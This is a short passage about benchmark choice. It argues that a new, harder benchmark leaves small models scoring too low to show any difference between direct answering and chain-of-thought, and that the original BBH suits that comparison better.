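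The best general-purpose model scored so low on the new benchmark that small models in 2025 would have scored too low to show much difference between direct answering and CoT. The original BBH is more useful for that comparison because small models score between about 20 and 80 percent on it.
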